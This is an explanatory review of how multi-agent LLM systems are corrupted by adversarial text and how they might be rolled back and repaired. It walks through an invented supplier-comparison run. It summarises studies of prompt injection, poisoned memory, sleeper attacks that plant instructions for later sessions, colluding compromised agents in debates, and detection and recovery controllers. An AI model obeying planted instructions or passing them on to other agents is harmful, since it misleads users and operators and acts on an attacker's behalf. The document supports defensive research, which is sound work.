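# Recovery from adversarial corruption in multi-agent LLM systems: when to roll back, and how

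## What is a corrupted run, and what would recovery restore?

Recovery from adversarial corruption is the repair of a system of AI agents after an attacker's text has shaped part of its work. The agents run on large language models (LLMs), programs that take in text and produce text. A developer turns a model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model outputs an action such as a web search, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. This repeats until the task ends. A multi-agent system links several of these loops. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, defines them as having at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. The participants may all run on the same model.

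A run is one execution of the system on one task, from the request to the final output. Its trajectory is the sequence of messages, reasoning steps, tool calls and states in that run. A trajectory is corrupted when its later steps depend on content that an attacker introduced. This can happen without any agent malfunctioning, since each may respond reasonably to the text it receives.

### How one agent's output reaches another

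A model retains no memory between calls, so the surrounding software assembles a context before each call from the agent's instructions, the task, earlier messages and tool results. To pass work between agents, the software copies the first agent's output into the second agent's context, where it is in the same stream of text as the second agent's instructions. A label giving the output's origin is also just text, and the next summary may leave it out.

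Developers connect agents in three common ways. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. A vote or a judging agent then settles the result. If one answer contains an attacker's claim, all the other agents read it in the next round. If they adopt it, their agreement looks like independent support although it has a single source, a weakness of collective decisions that Yang and colleagues also point out. In a pipeline, each agent does one stage of the work and passes the result on, often as a summary, so an attacker's claim can arrive reworded and without its source. Agents with a shared memory write to a common store and read from it later, perhaps in another run, so an attacker's content can influence them long after the exchange that introduced it.

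Attackers usually corrupt a run through prompt injection, in which a model receives attacker-written text as data but treats it as an instruction or a trusted fact. In *Agents of Chaos*, a review of attacks on agents, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) trace prompt injection to mixing trusted instructions with untrusted web pages, emails, tool outputs and messages in one context. Of the 57 attacks they classify as prompt injection, 52 take effect when the agent processes the attacker's text.

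Two kinds of agent can pass on corrupted content, and they need different repairs. An attacker directly controls a compromised agent, whereas an infected agent is an honest one that has taken up corrupted content from others. Cleaning a compromised agent's context achieves little because the attacker can write the same thing again, so the system has to remove or replace the agent. An infected agent's corruption is in the text it has received, so giving the old context to a fresh copy of the model would not remove it.

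### A run of twelve steps

Suppose a company asks four agents to compare two suppliers. A searcher collects information, an analyst compares it, a checker reviews the comparison and a writer produces the report. The agents form a pipeline and share a memory. The job takes 12 steps.

| Step | Agent | What happens | Does it rest on the poisoned page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searcher | Turns the request into a list of searches | No |
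| 2 | Searcher | Reads both suppliers' price lists | No |
| 3 | Searcher | Reads a poisoned page with a false claim: supplier A has lost its safety certificate | Yes |
| 4 | Analyst | Repeats the claim in a draft comparison | Yes |
| 5 | Analyst | Works out delivery costs from the price lists | Its figures do not, but the claim is in the analyst's context |
| 6 | Checker | Reviews the draft and accepts the claim | Yes |
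| 7 | Checker | Saves a note in shared memory: avoid supplier A | Yes |
| 8 | Writer | Emails the purchasing manager an interim recommendation for supplier B | Yes |
| 9 | Writer | Begins the report; a detector raises an alarm | Yes |
| 10–12 | Writer, checker | Finish, review and deliver the report | Not yet reached |

The attacker touched only a web page and controls none of the four agents, yet all four are infected by step 9. The company and its suppliers are invented, but research on control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker redirects what a system does next, describes similar routes. Yang and colleagues follow one such attack from outside content through trusted agents to an agent that can run code or send email. Each handoff can look valid to the agent that receives it, so finding the violation requires tracing the origin of the content and the authority behind the action across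 the whole run.

### Four layers of state

By step 9 the false claim has changed four kinds of state, and a repair to one does nothing for the other three.

The working context of the suspected agent, here the writer, is the easiest to fix because the software rebuilds it for each call and can leave out the offending passages. But the writer got the claim from other agents, whose contexts still hold the searcher's page, the analyst's draft and the checker's approval. If the system clears only the writer's context and continues the run, the claim will return the next time the writer sends the analyst a request.

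Persistent memory remains after the run ends. Next month, different agents working on a different task may retrieve the note about supplier A and act on it, and nothing in their run will look wrong. This delay is typical of attacks on memory. Truong-Le and colleagues found that 31 of the 34 attacks they classed as poisoned memory and retrieval take effect on later retrieval or recall. A detector that examines one exchange at a time can miss these attacks.

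The email belongs to the last layer, external effects, which are changes outside the system's own state. The purchasing manager may already have read it and called supplier B. No saved copy of the agents' state includes the manager's inbox, so the system can only compensate, for example by sending a correction.

How much of this damage a system can find depends on provenance, the record of where each piece of content came from and what was derived from it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents whose state lasts from one task to the next, describes a complete record in which each stored item would carry its value and seven other fields. These include the permission that lets the item influence actions, the chain of sources behind it, and a forward link to the decisions and side effects it has influenced. For the note of step 7, the chain would run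 back through the checker's approval and the analyst's draft to the page, and the forward link would list every later decision that used the note. According to the survey, most memory systems explicitly represent only the value. An operator who finds "avoid supplier A" in such a store cannot reliably tell whether it came from an audit or from a stranger's web page.

### Detection, containment and recovery

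Detection is the alarm at step 9, a possibly mistaken judgement that some output is adversarial. A separate rule, the trigger, determines when the system acts on alarms. It might act on a single alarm or wait for a second one. Whether the attack has succeeded by this point depends on how a study defines success.

Containment stops corrupted content from spreading. The system could suspend the writer, block messages between the agents, lock the shared memory and hold outgoing email. These steps are worth taking quickly, because a message stopped before delivery cannot become a note that someone has to find later. But even after perfect containment at step 9, the analyst's draft is still wrong, the note is still in memory and the manager still has the email. Yang and colleagues argue that removing the source does not restore the system once its effects have passed into memories, documents,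 credentials or newly created agents. Someone must also find what descends from the source, withdraw any authority it has acquired, repair the state, and then verify that the protected property holds again.

Recovery returns the run to a state that is free of the attacker's influence and from which the task can continue. Shutting the system down at step 9 and deleting everything the agents produced would remove the false claim, but the company would have no comparison of suppliers. Continuing with a warning at the top of every context would let the task proceed, but the false claim would remain.

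A workable test of recovery is that nothing the system goes on to use depends on the poisoned page. Recovery also cannot require a return to the exact run that would have taken place without the attack, because models often produce different text from the same input. The delivery costs from step 5 are hard to judge by the dependence test, because the analyst computed them from clean price lists but with the false claim already in its context. A cautious system discards them and does the work again. If the provenance record is detailed enough to show which inputs the calculation used, the system might keep them, at the risk that the claim affected the result in a way the record does not show.

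### Checkpoint, rollback and replay

A checkpoint is a saved state to which a run can return. Rollback returns some or all of the state to a checkpoint, and replay reruns the steps that depended on the repaired content. Suppose the system saved a checkpoint after step 2. Since the alarm came at step 9, the rollback depth, *h*, is 9 − 2 = 7 steps. The searcher then looks for information about the suppliers again, with the poisoned page excluded because the replay may otherwise repeat the attack. A checkpoint saved after step 6 would reduce the depth to 3 and leave much less work to redo, but rolling back to it would also restore three infected agents.

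A rollback restores only what the checkpoint covers. If the checkpoint holds only the agents' contexts, the note from step 7 stays in shared memory. If it also includes shared memory, the rollback can remove the note, but in a busy system it may also erase good notes that other runs have saved since the checkpoint. Neither kind of checkpoint covers the email.

The three operations come from databases, which have relied on them since the 1970s. A database groups changes into transactions that must take effect completely or not at all. For example, a transfer between two accounts needs both the debit and the credit. The database writes each change to a log before altering the stored data, which is called write-ahead logging. After a crash, it starts from a checkpoint, reapplies the changes of finished transactions from the log and reverses those of unfinished ones. The analogy with agents holds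 only in part. In the supplier run, the analyst finished step 4 without any error, so a procedure built for crashes would count the step as complete and preserve it. Point-in-time recovery is a closer match, because it lets an administrator who learns of a bad change return the database to its condition before that change, even though the transaction went through normally. But a database reapplies recorded changes and gets the same data every time, whereas an agent replay calls the model again and may get a different answer. Ding and colleagues list write-ahead logging and point-in-time recovery among the techniques that research on agents has yet to adopt.

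### How little researchers have studied recovery

Two reviews from 2026 measured the neglect of recovery, but they counted different things. Truong-Le and colleagues screened 186 sources on malicious attacks against agents, up to July 2026, and kept 98. From these they extracted 452 safeguards, counting each control that a source presented as distinct or tested as a defence. They classified 247 as preventive, 141 as detective, 48 as containment, 14 as corrective and 2 as recovery.

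Those last 2 safeguards, 0.4% of the total, would leave out most of what the supplier run needs after step 9. The review uses "recovery" for logging, revocation, notifying those affected and other parts of incident response. It classes memory cleanup, rolling back software dependencies and replacing agents as "corrective", a category with 14 safeguards. Combining the two classes gives a fairer figure of 16 out of 452, or 3.5%, but this is also uncertain. Before the team reconciled its records, one coder had listed 412 safeguards and the other 218, with 172 in common. On the records they could compare, the two chose the same type of control 69% of the time. The categories also overlap, since the review includes audit logs in its descriptions of both detective and recovery controls. These problems couldn't make the combined share large, but they do make the exact number unreliable.

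Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works, mostly from 2023 to June 2026, and recorded which operations on stored state each one deals with. Retrieval appears in 269 and writing in 200. Only 27, about 6%, offer any form of rollback, and none of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it requires. Several rounds of the team's search specifically targeted rollback, deletion and related subjects, which should have raised the rollback count.

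The survey's count of 27 combines three operations: reverting a stored fact, undoing a partly finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world. A method for backing out of a half-completed booking would count even if it could not trace a planted claim, so the total should not be read as 27 defences against attackers. According to the survey, reversing external effects is also rarer than the total suggests. The rollback label was hard to apply. When a second coder labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first coder's labels, the two agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as rollback. The survey gives a margin of several works either way and notes that rollback would remain far behind retrieval even if the count were several times higher.

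No work in the corpus from before 2025 dealt with rollback, but 9.5% of the work from 2026 does. The survey also describes two early measures related to recovery. MEMPROBE is a test that distinguishes finishing a task from having a recoverable memory. MTTR-A is the time a group of agents needs to detect and recover from drift in its reasoning, which can occur without an attacker.

Yang and colleagues judge that in multi-agent systems, too, researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment, and have studied how corruption spreads far more than how to repair it. Database operators routinely decide in advance how long a restoration may take and how much recent work it may lose. Ding and colleagues found no work that quantifies either for agents.

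## When does an attack on a long run count as successful?

To measure how well a system recovers, researchers first have to decide when an attack has succeeded, and on a long run they can disagree. For example, a false claim may enter the context and spoil two answers before a rollback removes it. A study that counts spoiled answers will record two successes for the attacker, while one that inspects the system's state afterwards may record none.

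One condition for a successful attack in *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2026) is that the context drifts, stays that way, and does not recover.

### How GT-MCP works

GT-MCP is a controller that stands between the user and three language models. Its name combines game theory with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for applications to pass data and tools to a model. In this design, defence is a game in which the controller commits to a rule for choosing answers and the attacker adapts to that rule.

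A turn consists of one user query and one answer. The controller keeps a validated context, made up of claims and summaries that it has already accepted. On each turn it adds new material, such as web pages and tool results, with labels that mark it as untrusted. It sends the same combined text to all three agents (GPT-5.3, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1), and each writes a candidate answer. The controller then splits every candidate into short claims and compares them with a graph of accepted claims, whose links show which claims support which. From this it calculates a trust score for each candidate:

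trust = α × causal support + β × agreement − γ × drift

Causal support, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the average confidence of the accepted claims that back the candidate's claims. Agreement is the candidate's average similarity in meaning to the other two answers. To measure drift, the controller drafts the context that would result from accepting the candidate and compares its mix of topics and claims with that of the current context. The operator sets the weights α, β and γ, which are all positive. The candidate with the highest score becomes the answer, and only that answer may change the validated context.

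If the winning answer's drift exceeds a threshold, the controller starts a recovery. It quarantines weakly supported and contradictory claims, along with the text linked to them, and returns to an earlier checkpoint. It decides how far back to go by weighing the remaining risk against the work lost. It then restores any later claims that still have support.

Jamshidi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot write to the validated context directly and controls at most one of the three agents on any turn. This limits how many agents are compromised but not how many are infected, because a poisoned page reaches all three. If all three accept it, their agreement raises the trust score. Causal support is the safeguard here, since a planted claim should have no support in the graph, but a claim that is new and true has none either. Causal support averaged only 0.098 over the evaluation, so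 the controller was usually choosing between answers that the graph hardly supported.

### Success as drift without recovery

The definition lists five things that a selected answer might do: bypass the controller's constraints, inject unsupported claims into the validated graph, manipulate tools, leak protected information, and cause "persistent contextual drift without triggering recovery". The definition joins these with "and", which, read literally, means that an attack must do all five to succeed.

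The rest of the paper makes sense only if meeting any one of the five conditions is enough. An earlier version of the definition says that the adversarial set "includes outputs that" do such things, and most of the attack types in the evaluation have only one or two of these aims. In a run with 172 attacks, a single model without the controller suffered successful attacks on 89 of 500 turns (17.8%). If all five conditions were required, every one of those 89 answers leaked protected information, manipulated a tool and met the other three conditions, which is hard to believe. Jamshidi and colleagues also write "and" elsewhere when they must mean "or", as when they say that the controller "either accepts the selected output and triggers" recovery.

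On the looser reading, "without triggering recovery" applies only to the drift, so a leaked password counts as a success even if the controller rolls back a moment later. In practice, a rollback can also keep a second condition from being met, by removing unsupported claims before they settle in the validated graph.

Jamshidi and colleagues also give each run an overall score, which sums causal support and agreement across turns and subtracts penalties for drift, successful attacks and recoveries. They penalize recoveries separately from successful attacks because a recovery shows that the controller detected instability and intervened, not that the attacker achieved anything. Recoveries still carry a penalty because they can discard good work.

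This approach makes sense for long runs because an attacker who wants to steer a run needs the planted content to last, so that it can influence later turns. In GT-MCP's graph, a claim gains confidence by appearing in successive checkpoints and passes that confidence to new claims that build on it, so a false claim that survives for a few turns can become evidence for the next one. Removing the false claim on the turn it arrives prevents this. Counting every corrupted answer as a successful attack would also ignore repair, so a system with excellent recovery could score the same as a system with none.

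A defender can satisfy the drift condition without defending anything. If a controller starts a recovery after every turn, drift without recovery is impossible, so no attack can succeed under this condition, even though the system can hardly accumulate any context and may be useless. On the strict reading of the definition, no attack of any kind would count as successful against such a controller. The problem would show up in the overall score if the penalty for recoveries were large enough, but not in the attack success rate.

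Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on the defender's detector. The same answer, with the same effect on the context, is a failed attack if the detection threshold is low enough that the controller recovers, and a successful one if the threshold is too high for that. If the score that triggers recovery is also the measure of drift, the results will also omit any drift that the score misses, and the paper describes no independent check of whether drift persisted. This matters most when an attacker keeps each turn's drift just below the threshold. The definition rightly counts that attack as a success, but only if someone can measure the drift.

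Some harm also happens before recovery can help. In the published algorithm, the controller returns the selected answer whether or not a recovery starts, and recovery repairs only the context. A user could therefore receive a false answer and act on it during a turn that counts as a failed attack under the drift condition.

### Two recoveries in 500 turns

The evaluation had 328 benign turns and 172 attack turns. The attacks included direct injection, poisoned search results, manipulated tool outputs, instructions that lay dormant for several turns, gradual steering, and a compromised agent that imitated the others. GT-MCP recorded no successful attacks. Its results stand against simpler defences and a version of the controller without recovery:

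| System | Successful attacks, % of all turns | Stable turns, % |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 17.8 | 71.6 |
| Majority vote of three models | 9.6 | 84.4 |
| Filter for suspicious outputs | 7.4 | 86.8 |
| Cleaning of retrieved text | 5.8 | 90.2 |
| GT-MCP without recovery | 1.6 | 96.8 |
| Full GT-MCP | 0.0 | 99.6 |

These percentages include benign turns in the denominator. If all 89 successes against the single model fell on attack turns, about 52% of the attacks on it succeeded. The first five systems also could not start a recovery, so persistent drift always counted against them.

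GT-MCP needed recovery on only 0.4% of 500 turns, which Jamshidi and colleagues present as a strength, but two activations are too few to assess the mechanism. Both worked, according to the paper, but a mechanism with a 22% success rate would have a 5% chance of succeeding twice in a row. The average rollback depth of 0.008 implies that both recoveries went back two checkpoints, so there is almost no variety in depth. Jamshidi and colleagues also don't compare the answers after a recovery with those from a run without an attack, which would show whether the system had returned to a good state.

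One recovery followed a direct injection and the other a poisoned search result. Neither followed a dormant instruction or an agent imitating agreement, although long-run attacks like these are the main reason to define an attack's success by whether it persists. The controller may have rejected all such attacks when it chose between candidates, or they may have caused drift that the score did not reflect. The results are consistent with both explanations.

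The version without recovery provides indirect evidence that recovery has an effect. Eight attacks succeeded against it (1.6%), compared with none against the full system. If each of the two recoveries had prevented only one successful attack, removing recovery would have added two, not eight. An unrepaired error may have caused further errors on later turns, but the paper does not trace them. Removing the drift score had a larger effect, raising the success rate to 4.5%.

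Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. The set-up specifies ten repetitions and 5,000 turns for each method, but the main results count 500 turns. The text defines drift as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that cannot exceed 1 (about 0.69 with natural logarithms), yet the two turns that triggered recovery had a drift of 27.63. The paper mentions an "operational" drift score that correlates with the Jensen–Shannon version, but doesn't explain how to calculate it. If two turns had a drift of 27.63 and the other 498 were near zero, the standard deviation should be about 1.75, but the paper reports 0.90. The paper also gives no number for the recovery threshold, so another team could not check how close the other attacks came to triggering a recovery, even if it knew how to calculate the score.

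Even if these problems have innocent explanations, the finding of zero successes should be treated with caution. If the attacks were independent, 172 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.7%. But they were not independent, because they all took place in one continuing context.

### Harmful actions and wrong answers

A simpler criterion counts an attack as successful once the system takes any harmful action. Evaluators can apply it without waiting for later turns, and a rollback cannot change the result. But it counts a half-finished attack the same as a complete one.

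*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, under which an attack succeeds only if the agent fully achieves the attacker's objective. If the attacker wants the agent to find a confidential file and email it to an outsider, finding the file is not enough. An evaluator, which may be another language model, compares the agent's actions with the sequence the objective requires. The benchmark has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments and covers five kinds of attack that unfold over several turns. In some, a malicious user persuades the agent step by step, while in others the attacker plants text in web pages, tool results or memory.

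Average success rates across the five kinds of attack ranged from 28.9% against Claude-4.5 to 81.5% against Qwen-3. The paper reports an overall rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but its five separate rates for that model average 60.2%. Spreading an attack over several turns often raised its success rate. When the attacker tried to add a malicious task to the user's own, a single message succeeded against GPT-4o in 62.5% of cases and a multi-turn attack in 79.9%. Against GPT-5.1 the rate rose from 2.1% to 21.5%, while Claude-4.5 resisted both versions every time. The defences that Jiang and colleagues tested remind the agent of its task or safety rules, or screen text for attacks. None of them rolls anything back, so the benchmark measures attack success without any repair of the run.

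An attack can also be counted as successful if the final answer is wrong. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of attacks on memory have mostly judged either the final answer or the quality of the retrieved content. The final answer is easy to score when the question has a known answer. But models also make mistakes when no one attacks them, so a study needs runs without an attack for comparison. A more serious problem is that an agent can send private data to a stranger and still answer correctly, and this criterion would count that attack as a failure.

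### Influence that outlasts the attack

Xu, Zhu and colleagues judge the agent's choice of tools instead. They first get an instruction to prefer a riskier tool into the agent's long-term memory. For most measurements, they then clear the conversation, so that the instruction can affect the agent only through memory, and give the agent an ordinary task. In the basic version, the attack succeeds if the agent's first action uses the risky tool although a safe equivalent is available. Storing the instruction does not count as success on its own, and they score that step separately.

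Two of the paper's criteria concern long runs. An attack meets the persistence criterion if the attacker's instruction still works after *k* benign turns, with no further action by the attacker. It meets the relapse criterion, which the paper calls resistance, if the agent returns to the risky tool after a user has told it to use safe ones. Attacks met each criterion in 100% of trials with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on each of two popular frameworks for building agents. The rate was zero when the agent's memory was clean or held a harmless preference.

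The test conditions favored the attacker. The planted instruction was written as a user's own preference, and the agent had standing instructions to follow stored user preferences. In the basic test, success rates were still at least 94.4% after the wording that gave those preferences priority was weakened. The risky tools were labelled copies of ordinary ones, so a success means the agent chose the wrong tool, which may or may not cause harm.

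The relapse test also covers only a weak kind of repair, in which a user states a new preference but the old instruction stays in memory, where the agent can retrieve it again. The 100% rate is good evidence that telling an agent to behave differently does not repair its memory, but it does not show what would happen if someone deleted the old instruction.

An attack's success depends largely on whether the instruction gets stored. When Xu, Zhu and colleagues made the system summarise conversations before saving them, between 61% and 64% of the instructions survived the summary, and all of those then worked.

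*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the same two stages in a benchmark of personal assistants. The attacker leaves text once, for instance in an email, and has no further access. The agent may copy the text into a memory file that the software loads at the start of every session, or into a list of scheduled tasks. A timer wakes the agent to carry out these tasks, by default every 30 minutes, even when the user is away. The benchmark contains 101 attacks in 12 scenarios, of which 35 act immediately, 30 act through scheduled tasks and 36 act through memory. A delayed attack counts as successful if the agent takes at least one harmful action in any of the five fresh sessions after the planting.

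Overall attack success rates ranged from 11.9% for GPT-5.4 to 63.4% for Qwen3-235B. These totals include immediate attacks, but success rates for delayed attacks varied much more between models. Attacks through scheduled tasks succeeded in 3.3% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 83.3% against Qwen3-235B.

Xu, Wang and colleagues report that planted instructions did not measurably fade over the five sessions. With Qwen3-235B, 23 of the 30 scheduled-task attacks worked in the first session and 21 in the fifth. This is not very surprising, because each session began with the same stored file and a similar prompt. The samples are also small for the strongest models. GPT-5.4 acted on nearly everything it had stored, but that was only one scheduled attack and three in memory. The researchers also told three of the models that they could inspect and edit their stored files. No agent corrected or deleted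 an entry in any of the five sessions, which is discouraging for any plan that relies on agents to correct their own files.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a "sleeper attack" more strictly. The attack must achieve the attacker's objective in a later interaction and not in the one where the content is planted. The paper's benchmark has 474 basic cases, each in four versions. In one version, the attack acts immediately. In the other three, the planted content stays in the conversation history, in memory, or in reusable skills (instructions an agent saves for repeating a type of task) until a later interaction.

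Most of Li and colleagues' tests use simulated tools, and the harmless user request that triggers the planted content comes in the next interaction, so the main results provide little evidence about long delays. Fixed rules determine whether an attack succeeded by checking that the agent took the required actions in the right order and with the right details. People who independently judged 100 cases agreed with each other on 97% of the decisions about whether the attack had succeeded. Of the seven models tested, Gemini-3-Flash was the one against which more than half of the attacks succeeded under each of three strategies. Reusable skills were the most vulnerable kind of storage overall. A low success rate for immediate attacks did not guarantee a low rate for delayed ones.

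### The supplier run under each criterion

In the supplier run, the attacker wants the delivered report to steer the company away from supplier A. In one version of the run, no alarm sounds and the report recommends supplier B. In another, an alarm sounds at step 9, and the system rolls the agents' contexts back to the checkpoint after step 2, excludes the poisoned page and delivers a correct report. But that checkpoint did not cover shared memory, so the note "avoid supplier A" is still there, and the email from step 8 has already gone out.

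Both versions then continue in the same way. The agents complete 20 unrelated tasks. The purchasing manager tells them that supplier A's certificate is valid, but nobody deletes the note. A month later, another run retrieves the note, and the new report leaves out supplier A.

| Criterion | No alarm | Contexts rolled back at step 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent drift without recovery | Success | Failure |
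| Any harmful action | Success | Success, because of the email |
| Full objective achieved during the run | Success | Failure |
| Wrong final answer | Success | Failure |
| Influence after *k* benign turns | Success | Success |
| Relapse after a correction | Success | Success |
| Planted in one run and triggered in another | Success | Success |
| Objective missed in the first run and met in a later one | Failure | Success |

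The rollback defeats the attack on three of the eight criteria. On the last, the strict sleeper definition, it turns a failed attack into a successful one, because that definition excludes an attack that has already achieved its objective in the first run. A study that used only this definition could make a partial recovery look worse than no recovery.

The first row applies only the drift condition from GT-MCP. On the looser reading of the full definition, the second version might still be a success, because the email could count as manipulation of a tool. The note could also count as an unsupported claim if the validated context included shared memory. If the rollback had removed the note as well, the attack would count as failed under all of the last four criteria, and only the email would still count as harm.

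## Do groups of agents recover without help?

When an attack fails against a system that can roll back, the agents, rather than the rollback, may have corrected the error. In the supplier run, the checker could have looked up supplier A's safety certificate at step 6 and removed the false claim from the draft. A rollback at step 9 would then have discarded good work for little benefit.

A fair test of a recovery method therefore compares it with the same system left alone. Suppose that 70 of 100 attacked runs would end well without intervention and 85 end well with it. The method's net gain is 15 runs, but it may also have done harm. For example, it may have rescued 20 of the 30 runs that would have failed and spoiled 5 of the 70 that would have succeeded. Its recovery rate, *r*, would then be 20/30, or 67%, and its disruption rate, *d*, would be 5/70, or 7%. Calculating either rate requires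 an estimate of how the runs would have ended without intervention.

Debates are a natural place to look for unaided recovery, since their purpose is to let agents correct one another.

### Outvoting and persuasion

Debating agents revise their answers after reading one another's, and a vote or a judging model then decides the result. An attacker can win by outvoting the honest agents or by persuading them. Three compromised agents out of five can win a majority vote on their own, but one out of three needs an honest agent to give the same wrong answer, either through persuasion or by its own mistake. Honest agents that are outvoted still have the right answer, so removing the compromised agents corrects the result, but agents that have been persuaded are infected and may keep giving the wrong answer after the attacker is gone.

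*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of persuasion, found no sign that infected agents recover. In its debates, one of three agents was instructed to argue for a wrong answer, and the group's accuracy fell by 10% to almost 40%. On a general knowledge test, GPT-3.5 groups lost about 30 percentage points of accuracy between the first answers and the last, while agreement with the adversary rose by 28 points. GPT-4o resisted best, and its agreement with the adversary fell on all four tests.

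Amayuelas and colleagues then extended the debate to as many as nine rounds to see whether the honest agents would return to the right answer. They report that agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not retract it. Their graph shows only the accuracy of the group's vote, which would also stay low if some agents returned to the right answer while others abandoned it, but the group did not recover in either case. Adding agents, up to six, raised overall accuracy, but accuracy still declined from round to round. Warning the honest agents about a possible adversary helped most models, but not all.

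### Three compromised agents out of five

In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents debated factual questions for one round. The attacker controlled three of them, which all argued for the same wrong answer. An orchestrator, a model that hands out the task and makes the final decision, read each agent's answer and reported evidence rather than taking a vote.

The attack turned the final answer from right to wrong on 28.30% of the questions that the group answered correctly without an attack. A majority vote would have gotten practically all of those questions wrong. Only 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one, the highest rate in any version of the attack. These percentages probably come from small counts, since they match 15 of 53 questions and 3 of 92 honest answers.

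The attackers succeeded most often when they agreed on the same wrong answer. When each of the three chose its own wrong answer, the success rate fell to 11.32%, and when they sent conflicting answers to different agents, it was 5.66%. The attack worked less often against newer models. With three colluding agents, it succeeded on 6.90% of questions when all the agents were GPT-5 and on 3.28% when they were GPT-6 Astra.

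An attacker can also win by making honest agents doubt their answer, without outvoting them or convincing them of a false one. In a debate about the highest-grossing film, both honest agents began with *Avatar*. After reading three confident reports for *Avengers: Endgame*, they searched their documents again and changed their answers to "Inconclusive" and "Ambiguous". The orchestrator then chose *Endgame*, citing the majority. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they count such a non-answer as a switch to a wrong answer. If they don't, the 3.26% figure omits some of the attacker's influence.

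Their figures also measure resistance more than recovery, because an agent that never becomes infected has nothing to recover from. In another test, fabricated documents misled three of five agents about the winner of a Nobel Prize. The orchestrator answered correctly by siding with the two agents that had clean documents, but none of the three infected agents changed its answer during the debate, so a longer run would have continued with all three still infected. Two or three rounds of debate did not help against colluding agents either, with success rates of 26.92% and 33.33%.

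### One misleading sentence in the shared evidence

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, measured repair directly, in groups with no compromised agents. The attacker adds one sentence to the evidence that is meant to be true but weakens the link between the evidence and the right conclusion. In one case, a correct note that some code stayed within its memory limits led a model to call the code safe, although it had a flaw that the note did not address.

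Hu and colleagues tested a team of GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Phi-4 on medical abstracts and computer code. They kept only cases that all three models answered correctly on the clean evidence and in which one of up to ten candidate sentences had misled Luna. All three agents then saw that sentence, answered separately, read one another's answers and revised once. A majority vote decided the team's answer. From these cases, they selected 232 in which the first vote was right and 232 in which it was wrong, so the starting error was 50.0% by design.

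Debate made the teams less accurate. Of the 232 teams that started out correct, 55 became wrong, while only 11 of the 232 that started out wrong became correct. This raised the error rate from 50% to 59.5%.

If the debate is treated as an intervention on the first vote, its recovery rate is *r* = 11/232, or 4.7%, and its disruption rate is *d* = 55/232, or 23.7%. For a starting error *e*, the final error is

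*e* + (1 − *e*)*d* − *er*

One round of debate therefore reduces error only when *er* > (1 − *e*)*d*, or equivalently when *e* > *d*/(*d* + *r*). At these rates the threshold is 55/66, so a group would have to be wrong more than 83% of the time before a round of debate improved its answers.

The sampling probably made repair look rarer than it is. In the code cases, every team in the wrong group was unanimous, so no member was left to argue for the right answer. In the correct teams, Luna had usually been misled already, if it responded to the sentence as it had earlier. Luna was the most accurate of the three models on clean evidence, so these teams often had a strong advocate for the wrong answer. There was also no control group in which agents reconsidered without reading one another, so some of the 66 changes may not have been caused by debate.

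### Why the two studies differ

The two studies had very different set-ups, which may explain why honest agents withstood three liars in one and gave way to a single sentence in the other.

| | Liu and colleagues, colluding agents | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Three of five agents | One sentence in the evidence |
| Evidence available to honest agents | Clean documents | The original evidence plus the sentence |
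| Models | Five copies of GPT-4o | Three different models |
| Final decision | Orchestrator | Majority vote |
| Cases included | Questions the group answers correctly without an attack | Only those in which the sentence had misled Luna |
| Rate of going from right to wrong | 3.26% of honest agents | 23.7% of teams |

The last row compares agents with teams, which exaggerates the gap. If a team is split two to one in favor of the right answer, the vote can reverse when either agent in the majority switches. If each of those two switches independently with probability 12.7%, the team loses the right answer 23.7% of the time. That is still about four times the rate for honest agents in the colluding test, so comparing agents with teams explains only part of the difference.

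Evidence probably matters more. An honest agent facing three liars can search its documents and find nothing to support them. When all the agents have read the same misleading sentence, there may be no false statement to find, and their agreement adds no information. Another result from Liu and colleagues fits this explanation. When they planted false documents for three of the five agents instead of controlling those agents, the attack's success rate rose from 28.30% to 60.38%. The models and the number of affected agents were the same, but the affected agents could now cite documents to an orchestrator that weighs citations.

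The number of attackers is a poor predictor by comparison, at least when the final decision does not depend on a vote. Differences between the models may also have contributed, since the two open-weight members of the mixed team were, on their own, more vulnerable than Luna to the misleading sentences about code. Although Luna is a recent model, the attack still overturned almost 60% of its correct answers in both subjects when it could try up to ten sentences.

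### Panels of mixed models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a different model might notice what they miss. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested this on difficult mathematics problems. They measured how often at least one honest agent had a wrong answer after four rounds of revision, counting only problems that every honest agent had first answered correctly. With two honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B and one compromised copy, this happened on 30.8% of those problems. Replacing one of the honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b cut the figure to 6.1%. For GPT-4.1, the same change reduced it from 9.1% to 5.4%.

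These loss rates overstate how much the remaining honest agent benefits, because the second measurement averages it with the newcomer. If the newcomer rarely loses a correct answer, the average improves even if the remaining agent is as easy to mislead as before.

A cleaner comparison leaves out the original adversary and counts only the Llama agents. Their final accuracy was 42% in a group of three copies, 71% when the third member was an honest gpt-oss-120b, and 22% when that gpt-oss-120b was compromised. The gpt-oss-120b agent clearly influenced its partners, but this may be because it is a stronger model, not because it is a different one. In a trial with two much weaker models on easier problems, an honest newcomer raised accuracy only from 40% to 44%.

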